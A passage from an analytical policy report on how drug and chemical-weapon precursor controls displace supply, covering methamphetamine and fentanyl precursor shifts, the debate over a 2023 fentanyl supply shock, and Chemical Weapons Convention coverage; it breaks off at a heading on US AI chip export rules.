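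Laboratories in Shan State originally used ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. China then monitored shipments more closely, police in the region seized more of the chemicals in transit, and Thailand banned pseudoephedrine tablets in 2012. Eligh says producers responded by adopting a wide range of other chemicals, many outside international control. They now choose their methods based on what is available and which suppliers in the region are facing disruption. Myanmar's trade statistics reflect none of these changes and show no imports of ephedrine or pseudoephedrine in any year from 1989 to 2024.

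The World Drug Report 2026 gives a different picture. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* finds that ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are still the precursors seized most often in East and Southeast Asia. Both accounts could be right. Customs officers have clear authority to seize a listed chemical, but an unlisted one can pass as ordinary industrial cargo, so seizures will tend to overstate the share of the older precursors. Some producers may also have returned to them.

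Controls elsewhere have done little to make methamphetamine from Shan State expensive. Eligh puts the wholesale price of a kilogram of crystal methamphetamine at about $425 where it is made and $7,000 in Bangkok. If a control doubled the price in Shan State and traffickers passed the extra $425 on to buyers, the price in Bangkok would rise by only 6 percent. To have a large effect there, a control would have to cause a shortage, as in California in 1995, which is difficult when producers can use so many chemicals.

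The trade can move when something disrupts it. Fighting in northern Shan State from October 2023 pushed trafficking routes south, and some production spread into northern Laos and became more visible in Cambodia. This relocation suggests that producers had other places to go, but war caused it, so it is not evidence that precursor controls drove them out.

### How much was relocation

The clearest case of relocation is methamphetamine production, which moved from the United States to Mexico. American laboratories closed, the share of imports rose, and users kept getting the drug. The controls probably sped up this move but did not start it, since Mexican suppliers already had a large share of the market before the retail limits. When producers later looked for ephedrine through Africa and Central America, their sourcing moved but the laboratories stayed in Mexico.

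After Mexico's ban, switching chemicals seems to have mattered more than relocating. Even if every country had enforced the controls on ephedrine, Mexican laboratories could still have made methamphetamine from P-2-P. Producers in Shan State made a similar switch without moving. Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine markets usually recover faster than heroin and cocaine markets because methamphetamine producers have more substitute chemicals and can move more easily.

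Global seizure figures cannot show precisely how much production has moved to other countries. From 2014 to 2024, the amount of methamphetamine seized worldwide tripled, while seizures of its precursors fell by 85 percent and the number of laboratories dismantled by 94 percent. UNODC attributes the declines partly to larger laboratories and relocation to countries with weaker controls. Some governments also stopped counting storage and dumping sites as laboratories, which lowered the laboratory count without any change in production.

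Traffickers can also alternate between the two responses. UNODC finds that they relied increasingly on P-2-P and related chemicals from 2014 to 2021, until some of these came under international control. After 2022, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back mainly to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of the methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024. Controlling more chemicals can therefore revive demand for the old ones, and traffickers will again look for countries where those are easy to buy.

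## Fentanyl precursors after China's 2019 ban

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anesthetic, and it is so strong that a small parcel can hold thousands of doses. In the mid-2010s, most of the high-purity fentanyl that reached the United States by parcel came from China. After China banned the whole family of fentanyl drugs in 2019, Mexican groups took over production, using Chinese precursors. American fentanyl deaths peaked in the year to June 2023 and have since fallen by about half. Some researchers attribute much of this fall to a precursor shortage. If they are right, a precursor control has saved tens of thousands of lives, even though traffickers could have sought the chemicals elsewhere.

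### Class-wide scheduling

Governments usually schedule drugs one at a time, by name, so chemists can evade the controls by making close relatives of a listed drug, as they do with precursors. This is a particular problem with fentanyl. By April 2026, INCB had counted 183 fentanyl-related substances with no known legitimate use, and UNODC estimates that laboratories could make thousands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

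Class-wide scheduling controls every substance that fits a described chemical structure, so a new variant is illegal from the day someone first makes it. According to Liu's (2026) congressional committee testimony, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, China announced such a rule for fentanyl-related substances on 1 April 2019, and it took effect on 1 May.

China's 2019 rule controls fentanyl drugs as a class, but China still lists their precursors by name. Precursors are harder to control as a class because makers of medicines, pesticides and plastics use the same chemistry, so a broad definition would probably cover many of their products too.

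China was also slow to list fentanyl precursors. UN member states put two of them under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico's Role*. China's controls on the 2022 group took effect only in September 2024, and its controls on the last two in July 2025. So for well over a year China, the world's largest seller of chemicals, had not carried out part of the 1988 convention, to which it was a party.

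### Production moves to Mexico

The ban achieved its immediate purpose. In 2016 and 2017, 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from shipments into the United States came from China. The US State Department reported in March 2025 that officers had detected almost none coming directly from China since 2019.

Production is now concentrated in Mexico. Fentanyl seizures at the southern US border began to rise in June 2020, about a year after the ban, according to *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), a study from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia. More searching could explain part of that rise, but deaths also increased. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were involved in a record 77,695 American overdose deaths in the year to June 2023. The ban therefore probably did not reduce the total supply for long.

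China's 2019 ban probably sped up a shift of fentanyl production to Mexico that had already begun. Mexico listed two fentanyl precursors in July 2017, and Brookings' *China and synthetic drugs control* includes an official photograph from December 2018 of pills seized at a fentanyl laboratory in Mexico City. Nobody knows how much fentanyl Mexico was making before May 2019, so the ban's leakage rate can't be calculated.

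Only the last stage of production moved out of China. Chinese companies could no longer legally sell the finished drug, but they could still sell its ingredients, and China remained the main source of them. The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 calls China and India the primary source countries for fentanyl precursors and pill presses. The US Treasury also says that one Mexican bank, CIBanco, handled more than $2.1 million in payments between 2021 and 2024 from companies in Mexico to Chinese companies that shipped precursors for illegal use, though it has not published all its evidence for this.

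As with methamphetamine from Shan State, a control on these chemicals works only if it causes a shortage, because production costs are a tiny part of the final price. NSDPI estimates that a kilogram of fentanyl costs about $1,000 to make and was worth $50,000 to $110,000 on American streets in 2023.

### Has sourcing moved to India?

India has a large pharmaceutical industry and is the most obvious alternative to China. The threat assessment names the two countries together, but the passage includes no shares and no information on whether India's role has grown.

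The February 2026 Virginia study counted shipments to Mexico from January 2020 to September 2025 by exporters that Altana, a company that maps supply chains, had flagged as a narcotics risk. The study used Altana's commercial shipping records and classified a shipment as "risky" if its customs code matched a chemical used to make fentanyl or methamphetamine.

| Supplier's country | Shipments | "Risky" shipments | Share of all "risky" shipments |
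|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3,893 | 1,032 | 83% |
| India | 267 | 135 | 11% |
| United States | 324 | 16 | 1% |
| All others and unknown | 501 | 65 | 5% |

About half of the Indian shipments were risky in this sense, compared with about a quarter of the Chinese ones. The study concludes from this that most Indian shipments are linked to fentanyl precursors, but that goes beyond its evidence. Its risky category includes methamphetamine chemicals, which account for about twice as many shipments as fentanyl chemicals across all countries. The customs codes are also very broad. Among the three largest importers, the one with the most fentanyl-related shipments was a flavor and fragrance company, which the researchers think was most likely making perfume and food ingredients.

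The table also covers nearly six years as a single period, so it doesn't show whether India's share rose after Chinese supply tightened. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether sourcing moved to India. The counts also don't show weights.

NSDPI's June 2026 study, which reported the changes in routing described earlier, covered a wider set of chemicals and extended the period to April 2026. It also found that the chemicals never passed through some of the apparent transit hubs. If a trading company registered in Singapore sells drums that sail directly from Shanghai to Mexico, a database may record Singapore as part of the route. The study therefore recommends checking the Mexican port of entry to see whether a route is physically plausible. Without that check, an analyst could mistake a change in where companies register for displacement of the chemicals.

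Criminal cases are better evidence that some Indian companies supply the trade. SupplyChainBrain's *Indian Companies Charged with Importing Fentanyl Chemicals into U.S.* reports that federal prosecutors in New York charged Raxuter Chemicals and another Indian company with smuggling fentanyl precursors into the United States and Mexico. According to the prosecutors, Raxuter's founder, Bhavesh Lathiya, discussed selling precursors during a video call with an undercover American officer in October 2024, and the company sent 20 kilograms to New York a month later, labeled as an antacid.

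The Virginia researchers would also miss a shipment falsely labeled as an antacid, because antacids have a different customs code. India's true share could therefore be higher than 11 percent, but Chinese exporters mislabel goods too. The evidence supports calling India a second source, but it does not show that India has replaced China or that its share is growing.

### Export licenses for North America only

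After the American and Chinese presidents met in October 2025, the White House announced that China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others to every destination. The rule China issued in November was narrower. It required a license to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada or Mexico, but Liu notes that exporting them to other countries did not require one.

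A rule tied to the destination depends on the exporter declaring it truthfully, so precursors can still be routed through a third country, as described earlier. If a laboratory in Mexico orders through a trading company in Guatemala, the seller needs no license for export to North America, and Chinese customs would have to investigate a shipment that appears to comply.

Other controls may still catch the shipment. China must notify Guatemala of the export if the chemical is in the 1988 convention's tables and Guatemala has asked for notifications. But the convention covers only seven fentanyl precursors, so some of the 13 chemicals probably fall outside it. For those, requiring a license for all destinations would block this indirect route, but it would also mean more paperwork for lawful exporters.

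There is no good public evidence yet of how many traffickers use this detour. The June Virginia study covers only about five months under the new rule, and a trading company's address in its data could be mistaken for a transit route.

China has extended the list twice, each time around a presidential meeting. In May 2026 it added three chemicals, for a total of 16, and warned companies about eight others that criminals could divert to drug production. It added more in September, apparently two, since Xinhua described a list of 18.

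This timing suggests that China can act quickly when its leaders want an agreement, and gives some reason to doubt that enforcement would survive a serious dispute. Liu argues that Congress should judge the controls by refused licenses, seizures, prosecutions and closed companies. China has published little about these, and they are much harder to verify than a longer list of controlled chemicals.

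### The case for a supply shock

Deaths involving synthetic opioids fell to 37,393 in 2025, 52 percent below the peak. In January 2026, *Science* published *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, by Kasey Vangelov, Keith Humphreys and four other drug policy researchers. They argue that a major disruption to the fentanyl trade began in mid-2023, possibly because of Chinese action against precursor sellers.

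The first evidence of a supply shock is a drop in purity, because dealers who run short often dilute a drug instead of raising its price. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, reports that the average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25 percent at its peak in 2023 to 11 percent at the end of 2024. The amount of fentanyl in counterfeit pills fell as well.

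Seizures also declined. The number of fentanyl samples reported by American forensic laboratories fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. The weight seized at the Mexican border fell from about 12,100 kilograms in 2023 to 5,200 in fiscal year 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *How changing drug demand could reshape violence in Mexico*. Less policing could produce the same pattern, but Caulkins and Reuter, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, point out in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?* that federal enforcement was intense at the time.

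The researchers then searched drug forums on Reddit for "drought" and related words, and read the posts to check that they were about fentanyl. Complaints of a shortage jumped in July 2023. There were so many that moderators temporarily banned the subject, and complaints surged again when the ban was lifted in mid-2024. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl, but this evidence does not depend on police seizures, and the timing fits.

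The comparison with Canada helps to locate the cause. The United States gets finished fentanyl from Mexico, while Canadian producers mostly import precursors and make the drug themselves, so a crackdown in Mexico or at the US border should have had little effect on Canada. Yet opioid deaths in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, along with hospital admissions and ambulance calls. Both supply chains start with Chinese chemicals, so the researchers suspect that the disruption began in China.

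### Objections to the Chinese explanation

The dates are a problem for this account because deaths began to fall in mid-2023, before China agreed to cooperate at a summit that November. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reports that Humphreys thinks China may have begun its crackdown months before the announcement. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug policy expert at the Brookings Institution, doubts this because relations were still tense and Beijing would have wanted to publicize its efforts. The Chinese embassy says the government has closed 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements since October 2023, but deaths were already falling by then. The new precursor listings of 2024 and 2025 came later still. There is no direct evidence that Chinese action started the shortage, though it could have prolonged it.

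Other events fit the start of the decline better. In May 2023 Mexico strengthened its precursor law and created a system requiring companies to report movements of controlled chemicals within 24 hours. Shipments from the exporters in the February Virginia study fell from June onward. Earlier that year, Mexican forces had captured Ovidio Guzmán López, which destabilized the Sinaloa Cartel, the country's main fentanyl producer, according to NSDPI's *Cartel Decapitation Disrupts Fentanyl Supply Chains* (2026). Neither the new law nor the capture readily explains the decline in Canada. American prosecutors also charged three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023, which could have frightened sellers who supplied both countries, although nobody has shown that it did.

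Many public health experts think the fall in deaths had more to do with treatment and changes in how people use drugs. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) examines several of these explanations. Reuter is defending his own earlier conclusion, but the essay gives figures that readers can check.

Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without a prescription in the United States in 2023. If it had caused the decline in deaths, ambulance crews should have found many more patients who had already received it. The share of such patients rose only from about 16 to 20 percent, and much of that increase seems to reflect better records. Monthly ambulance calls involving naloxone fell by 25 to 30 percent, which suggests that fewer people were overdosing. Canada had made naloxone available in 2016, seven years before its deaths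 began to fall.

The government also made it easier for doctors to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed. Midgette and Reuter conclude that neither policy was large enough to explain a 50 percent fall, though both almost certainly saved lives.

Midgette and Reuter are less dismissive of changes in drug use as a cause of the decline. Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, a veterinary sedative that can cause severe wounds. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, stopping, or taking the drug in a different way. The number of users may also have shrunk, partly because fentanyl killed some 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023. They find little evidence that a fall in the number of users drove the decline,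 but official surveys of drug use are too poor to rule it out.

### A regional test of the purity data

In September, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues published the most detailed challenge, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (2026). They read the monthly purity figures off the DEA chart used in the *Science* article and compared them with deaths in four American regions. If purity drives deaths, deaths should rise when purity rises as well as fall when it falls.

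| Region | Change in death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 | Change in death rate, October 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

In the first period, national purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 percent, but the death rate rose only in the West. The Midwest's death rate fell by almost half before the large drop in purity began, so a supply shock in mid-2023 cannot explain all of that decline.

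In the second period, purity fell from 24.7 to 11.2 percent and deaths fell everywhere. But the researchers warn that many things changed after the pandemic, and two series can move together without one causing the other. To illustrate this, they found a correlation of 0.63 between fentanyl deaths and consumer price inflation, higher than the 0.37 that the *Science* article reported between purity and deaths.

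The purity data may also be misleading. In 2023 and 2024, DEA laboratories concentrated on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. This would have raised the recorded average, and some of the later fall could reflect a return to testing ordinary samples. The same bias could have hidden an earlier fall in street purity, so it does not clearly favor either side.

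These results seriously weaken the purity evidence, but they do not rule out a shortage. Each regional test used only 12 or 15 months of data, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The Reddit posts and the fall in seizures are separate evidence. The regional figures are also consistent with a national cause. Before October 2023 the figures for the four regions moved very differently, but over the following year all four fell by 44 to 49 percent. A shortage could produce that pattern, but so could a general recovery from the pandemic.

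*Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* gives a rough estimate of how much supply mattered. Fentanyl's share of seized drug samples fell from 28.8 to 23.2 percent between late 2022 and late 2024. Based on differences between states, that change was associated with about 9 percent of the fall in deaths. This probably understates the role of supply, because a sample containing fentanyl is counted the same way even if it has been diluted. Still, the estimate falls far short of showing that supply was the main cause.

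A fentanyl shortage probably contributed to the fall in deaths, but how much is unknown. The claim that China caused the shortage has less support.

### Why the shortage might have lasted

Earlier precursor shortages often ended quickly, and even California's in 1995 was largely over within 18 months. Fentanyl deaths were still falling in 2025, two years after the decline began. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* says the decline has lasted longer than many experts would have expected, since producers still have other chemicals and methods available. The researchers cannot explain why traffickers have not turned to India, according to Partnership to End Addiction, an American nonprofit.

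A lack of manufacturing capacity outside China is unlikely to be the reason. As the shipment stopped in March 2025 showed, a few tons of precursor can make a very large amount of fentanyl, so a few willing manufacturers could supply a large part of the American market.

A reliable seller may be harder to find. A Mexican buyer needs a supplier who will send the right chemical, disguise the shipment and accept payment without informing the police. Chinese companies had built this business over years, partly through online advertising. Removing advertisements and closing some companies could cut off many buyers from their suppliers even if most factories stayed open. The DEA reported in 2025 that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign customers and that many Mexican producers were having difficulty obtaining key precursors.

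Enforcement can have this effect without reaching every seller, although some supply remains available. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told the Inquirer that the company still sold controlled chemicals abroad, including to Mexico, and that doing so was "not much trouble." But the company sold much less than before, and others had left the business.

China also added controls in 2024, in 2025 and twice in 2026. Traffickers can work around a single restriction, but repeated ones can close a new source soon after they find it. This could help explain why the shortage continued, but not why it started, since it began before the new listings.

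India also belongs to the 1988 convention, and its companies risk prosecution in the United States, as the Raxuter case showed. A trafficker looking for a new supplier there therefore faces some of the same dangers as in China.

Alternatively, demand may have fallen. If fewer people use fentanyl and they take smaller amounts, deaths can stay low even after the supply of precursors recovers, and traffickers have less reason to rebuild it. The long period of low deaths is surprising if a precursor shortage was the main cause, but much less so if people's habits changed. Better data on street-level purity would help distinguish the two explanations. If purity recovers and deaths stay low, the shortage probably did not keep them down.

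## Chemical weapons: a treaty with 193 members and four states outside

Chemical weapons have precursors too, but the buyer is more often a government than a criminal. Iraq was such a buyer in the 1980s, when it was at war with Iran. In March 1984, United Nations experts confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used against Iranian troops. Iraq could not yet make most of the ingredients, so it ordered them from foreign companies, often in the name of a state pesticide firm. Many were ordinary industrial goods, such as thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor that ink and dye makers also use.

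### From Iraq's orders to the Australia Group

Several Western governments began to require export licenses for such chemicals in 1984, but each wrote its own list. A chemical that needed a license in one country could leave a neighboring one without any check, and Iraq's buyers looked for these gaps. Australia proposed that the supplier countries compare their rules, and 15 of them met with the European Commission in Brussels in June 1985. They became known as the Australia Group, which now has more than 40 members.

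The group has no treaty. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment, and each applies the lists through its own licensing law. They also tell each other which sales they have refused. Before approving an order that another member has refused, a member is expected to consult the one that refused it, so a buyer gains little by trying one country after another.

The founding members did not include all of Iraq's suppliers. Iraq later told UN inspectors that its largest sources of precursors were in Singapore, the Netherlands, Egypt, India and West Germany, but only the Netherlands and West Germany belonged to the group in 1985. Iraq's totals cover the whole program, so they don't show how much of the trade moved to Asia and Egypt after Western countries tightened their rules. Enforcement inside the group was also poor. The trader Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with thiodiglycol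 into the late 1980s, and a Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for doing so. By the late 1980s Iraq was also building plants near Fallujah to make its own precursors.

### Three schedules and a ban on trade with outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they own. It also sorts toxic chemicals and precursors into three schedules, based on how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. The criteria and most of the dates below come from a summary of the treaty by NTI, an American security nonprofit.

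| Schedule | Chemicals | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High value for weapons, little or no industrial use (sarin) | Banned since April 1997 |
| 2 | Significant value for weapons, some commercial use (thiodiglycol) | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | Some value for weapons, made in large amounts for industry (phosgene) | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

The treaty text published by FAS sets the inspection threshold for Schedule 2 plants at 10 kilograms, one ton or 10 tons a year, depending on the chemical. The threshold for Schedule 3 plants is 200 tons a year.

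The ban on Schedule 2 trade covers imports from non-members as well as exports to them, according to a US rule reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Suppose country C stays outside the treaty and a dye works there wants 50 tons of thiodiglycol. No company in any of the 193 member states may sell it to the dye works, however harmless the intended use, so C must make the chemical or find another non-member that does. If C already has a thiodiglycol factory, that factory loses every customer in the member states. The rule therefore restricts what a non-member can buy and gives its chemical industry a reason to lobby for joining. The 1988 drug convention has no such ban, so its members may sell precursors to a country that never signed.

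Schedule 3 chemicals are much easier for C to get. Before the shipment leaves, C's government must certify that the chemicals are for permitted purposes only and that nobody will pass them on to another country. According to the treaty text on Acts Online, the certificate must also state the types and quantities, the end use, and the name and address of each end user. But the exporter can't check these statements, because OPCW, the organization that runs the treaty, doesn't inspect plants in non-member states. Orders from middlemen are a further difficulty. OPCW's *Paragraph 32 of Part VII and Paragraph 26 of Part VIII* (1998), a decision of the members' annual conference, addresses what a certificate should contain when the buyer is a trading house. The treaty called for a review of the Schedule 3 rules after five years, but members have never extended the ban to these chemicals.

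### Did the ban bring states in?

The dates on which states joined offer a rough test of whether governments feared losing Schedule 2 trade. If they did, some should have hurried to join before the ban took effect in April 2000. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists eight states that joined in all of 1999 and six that joined between 14 February and 20 April 2000: Eritrea, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Colombia, Malaysia and Serbia.

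This is suggestive, but the numbers are small and the list doesn't include states' reasons for joining. Membership begins 30 days after a state deposits its papers, so Colombia, Malaysia and Serbia all acted too late to be members on 29 April. They may have wanted to keep the interruption short, or the timing may be a coincidence. Another six states joined between August and November 2000, after the deadline, though the ban could have influenced them too. A trade motive is plausible for Malaysia and Colombia, which had chemical imports to protect, but harder to see for Eritrea.

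A deadline can also prompt states to join a treaty when little trade is at stake. Eighteen states joined in April 1997, just before the treaty took effect, although the only trade ban that began then covered Schedule 1 chemicals, which hardly anyone trades. States that joined by the time the treaty took effect became founding members with a say in setting up the new organization.

The states that had pursued chemical weapons joined the treaty for reasons other than its trade ban. Libya joined in January 2004, weeks after agreeing with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programs. Iraq joined in 2009, six years after an invasion removed its government. Syria joined in 2013, under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The trade ban may have persuaded some states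 with no interest in chemical weapons to join, but there is no known case of it persuading a state that wanted them.

The Australia Group also makes joining the convention less attractive to governments that expect the group's members to refuse them chemicals whether or not they sign. The convention promises its members the fullest possible exchange of chemicals for peaceful purposes, but Australia Group members can still refuse to sell to a treaty member they distrust. NTI notes that some states complain about this.

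### The four states outside

Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 193 members when it stopped updating its page in April 2026, and there is no sign that any of the four has joined since.

**Israel** signed the treaty in January 1993 but has never ratified it. The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon-control treaty*, a 2015 post on a disarmament blog, describes Israel's position as "peace-first", meaning that it sees little benefit in collective arms control while its region is so violent. J.P. Zanders, who writes the blog, added in 2021 that there was no visible movement toward ratification. Israel still sent six observers to the members' conference in November 2024, where its ambassador made a statement, according to OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025). It also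 bases its export controls on the Australia Group's lists, so it may do more to stop diversion than some treaty members.

**Egypt** has not signed. It objects to giving up chemical weapons while Israel keeps nuclear ones and remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Zanders thinks that neither Egypt nor Israel would lose any security by joining and that both stay out for symbolic reasons. That may be right militarily, but if Egypt is withholding its signature as leverage, it would lose that leverage by joining.

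**North Korea** did not formally respond to any of the OPCW's approaches in the year to August 2025. South Korea has long estimated the North's stockpile of chemical agents at 2,500 to 5,000 tons, but the North denies having one. In 2017 attackers used the nerve agent VX to kill the North Korean leader's half-brother at an airport in Malaysia.

**South Sudan** remains outside the treaty mainly because it lacks administrative capacity. It became independent in 2011 from Sudan, which is a member. Zanders was fairly optimistic in 2015 that it would join, though he noted that the expected date kept slipping as peace efforts failed. It still sends observers and attends briefings.

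More trade pressure would probably not persuade any of the four states to join. Israel has accepted the ban on Schedule 2 trade for 26 years despite its large chemical industry. Egypt's condition for joining is a change in Israeli nuclear policy, which no chemical exporter can offer. North Korea is already under much wider sanctions, and South Sudan needs lawyers and officials more than incentives.

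### Syria: a member that kept its weapons

Syria damaged the convention far more as a member than any of the four states outside it has. It joined weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Much of the disarmament that followed went well. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared and all the declared chemicals shipped out of the country in 2014.

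The weakness was that inspectors work from a list of weapons and sites that the new member itself declares. The OPCW raised 26 issues with Syria's list from 2014 onward and had resolved only seven by May 2026. Meanwhile, Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Flatoff (2026) describes a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, more than seven years after it joined.

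Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 a team searching undeclared sites found munitions, chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. The Syrian rights group SNHR says the find included more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, precursors for sarin, and mixing equipment. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

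Ghouta-type rockets suggest that Syria hid part of its old arsenal in 2013. It is less clear whether it also made new agents afterwards. If the sarin used in the 2017 attack came from hidden stock, better export checks after 2013 could not have prevented that attack. If Syria bought new precursors, some supplier or transit country failed to stop them.

Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The search is far from over. By May, OPCW had visited just over 20 of the suspected sites, and 75 undeclared gas cylinders had disappeared from one near Aleppo. Syria's ambassador to OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. Koblentz warns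 in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States, long a supporter of this work, has stopped funding the search for chemical weapons and their destruction.

### Members without laws, and late declarations

Most of the other gaps are administrative. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists the minimum set of laws that every member needs, even one with no relevant industry. They include controls on scheduled chemicals, reporting of imports and exports, a ban on the activities the treaty forbids, and penalties. As of July 2025, 130 of the 193 members had all of these laws, 36 had some, and 27 had none or had not reported any. These figures come from governments' own answers to a questionnaire, and only nine of the 27 replied to the latest one. All but one member had set up the office meant to deal with OPCW.

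Members must also declare each year what they did with scheduled chemicals and at other chemical plants. For declarations covering 2025, 72 states met the 31 March 2026 deadline, including six with nothing to declare, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For 2024, 90 states with relevant activities filed, 21 of them late.

Those figures resemble the drug convention's reporting gap, but many of the delays are harmless. Belgium's 2024 declaration was one day late and Singapore's was four days late. Kuwait's delay was more serious because its declaration covered Schedule 2 plants and arrived on 30 March 2026, a year after it was due. Iran filed early for 2024 but missed the deadline for 2025, which fell a month after the United States and Israel went to war with it.

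A separate set of declarations, in which members must announce in advance what they expect to do at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants, gives a better idea of coverage. Only 37 members, about a fifth of the total, expected any such activity in 2026, so declared production of these chemicals is concentrated among them. All filed on time except Belgium and Turkey, which were less than a week late. These 37 producers are far more relevant to supply than the share of the world's population the treaty covers, which InDepthNews' *All stakeholders have a role to play* puts at 98 percent, citing the OPCW. Nobody publishes the producers' share of world output, but it must be high, though the count excludes Israel's industry.

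The 27 members without reported laws could still serve as transit countries. A trading company in one of them can import a Schedule 3 chemical from another member without an end-use certificate, because the treaty requires certificates only for transfers to non-members. If the country has no law on re-export, the company can send the chemical on without committing a crime there.

### Chemicals on no schedule, and small groups

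Under the convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it as one, whether or not it is on the treaty's schedules. Chlorine, the gas used at Douma, is not on any schedule because the world uses enormous amounts of it to treat water and make plastics. Using it to kill people breaks the treaty, but a country can import it without declaring the purchase to the OPCW or providing a certificate. The trade rules apply only to scheduled chemicals, so buyers can evade them by switching to unlisted ones, as they can with controls on drug precursors.

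Members can amend the treaty's schedules, which list the chemicals it controls, but the process is slow. In March 2018, attackers in England used a Novichok nerve agent, developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy. The schedules did not name Novichok agents at the time. Members added two families of them to Schedule 1, along with some other chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020.

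Non-state groups are a harder problem because they need so little material. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo bought its precursors through front companies, made sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. The treaty was not yet in force, but its inspection thresholds would have been little help against a secret laboratory supplied by domestic purchases. National law helps in such cases by letting police prosecute people for preparing an attack and by making sellers check their customers. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state, including the four outside the convention, to act against the spread of these weapons. Groups can also steal finished weapons. Israel gave this risk as its reason for bombing Syrian chemical sites after Assad fell, and it is one reason to worry about the missing cylinders.

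### Is it the coverage, or do few states want the weapon?

The OPCW calls the convention the world's most successful treaty for eliminating a category of weapons of mass destruction, and the record supports much of this claim. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last of the stockpiles that members had declared by then.

Control of inputs cannot explain why the United States, Russia, India and South Korea destroyed their declared stockpiles, since all four had chemical industries that could have kept supplying them. They gave the weapons up because they no longer thought them worth having. Modern armies can protect their soldiers with masks and suits, and conventional or nuclear weapons can serve most of the military purposes of gas. The treaty probably reduced demand further, since governments feel safer disarming when inspectors are checking their rivals.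 This benefit of wide membership is unrelated to displacement.

Coverage matters most when a state wants chemical weapons and has to import the ingredients. Iraq was in that position in the early 1980s and needed thousands of tons over several years. Nearly all producing countries now license exports, so a buyer on that scale would find it much harder to go unnoticed. But very few governments have tried since, so there is little evidence of how well the controls would work. Syria kept an arsenal after joining the treaty, and North Korea, which has not joined, apparently has a large one.

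On this evidence, low demand explains more of the treaty's success than coverage does, though nobody has separated their effects. Most governments that cannot buy nerve agent precursors were never trying to. The drug treaties lack this advantage because traffickers earn money from every kilogram and will keep looking for another supplier.

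## United States chip rules: country tiers and reach over foreign-made goods

The treaties on drugs and chemical weapons bind only the states that join them. The United States has tried to control AI chips without a treaty. American companies design most advanced chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, so a law covering only exports from the United States would miss most of the trade. The United States therefore claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which is known as extraterritorial reach. If this works, a factory in a country with no chip controls still has to follow the American ones, so it matters less how many other countries adopt their own.

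### A chip from Taiwan, step by step

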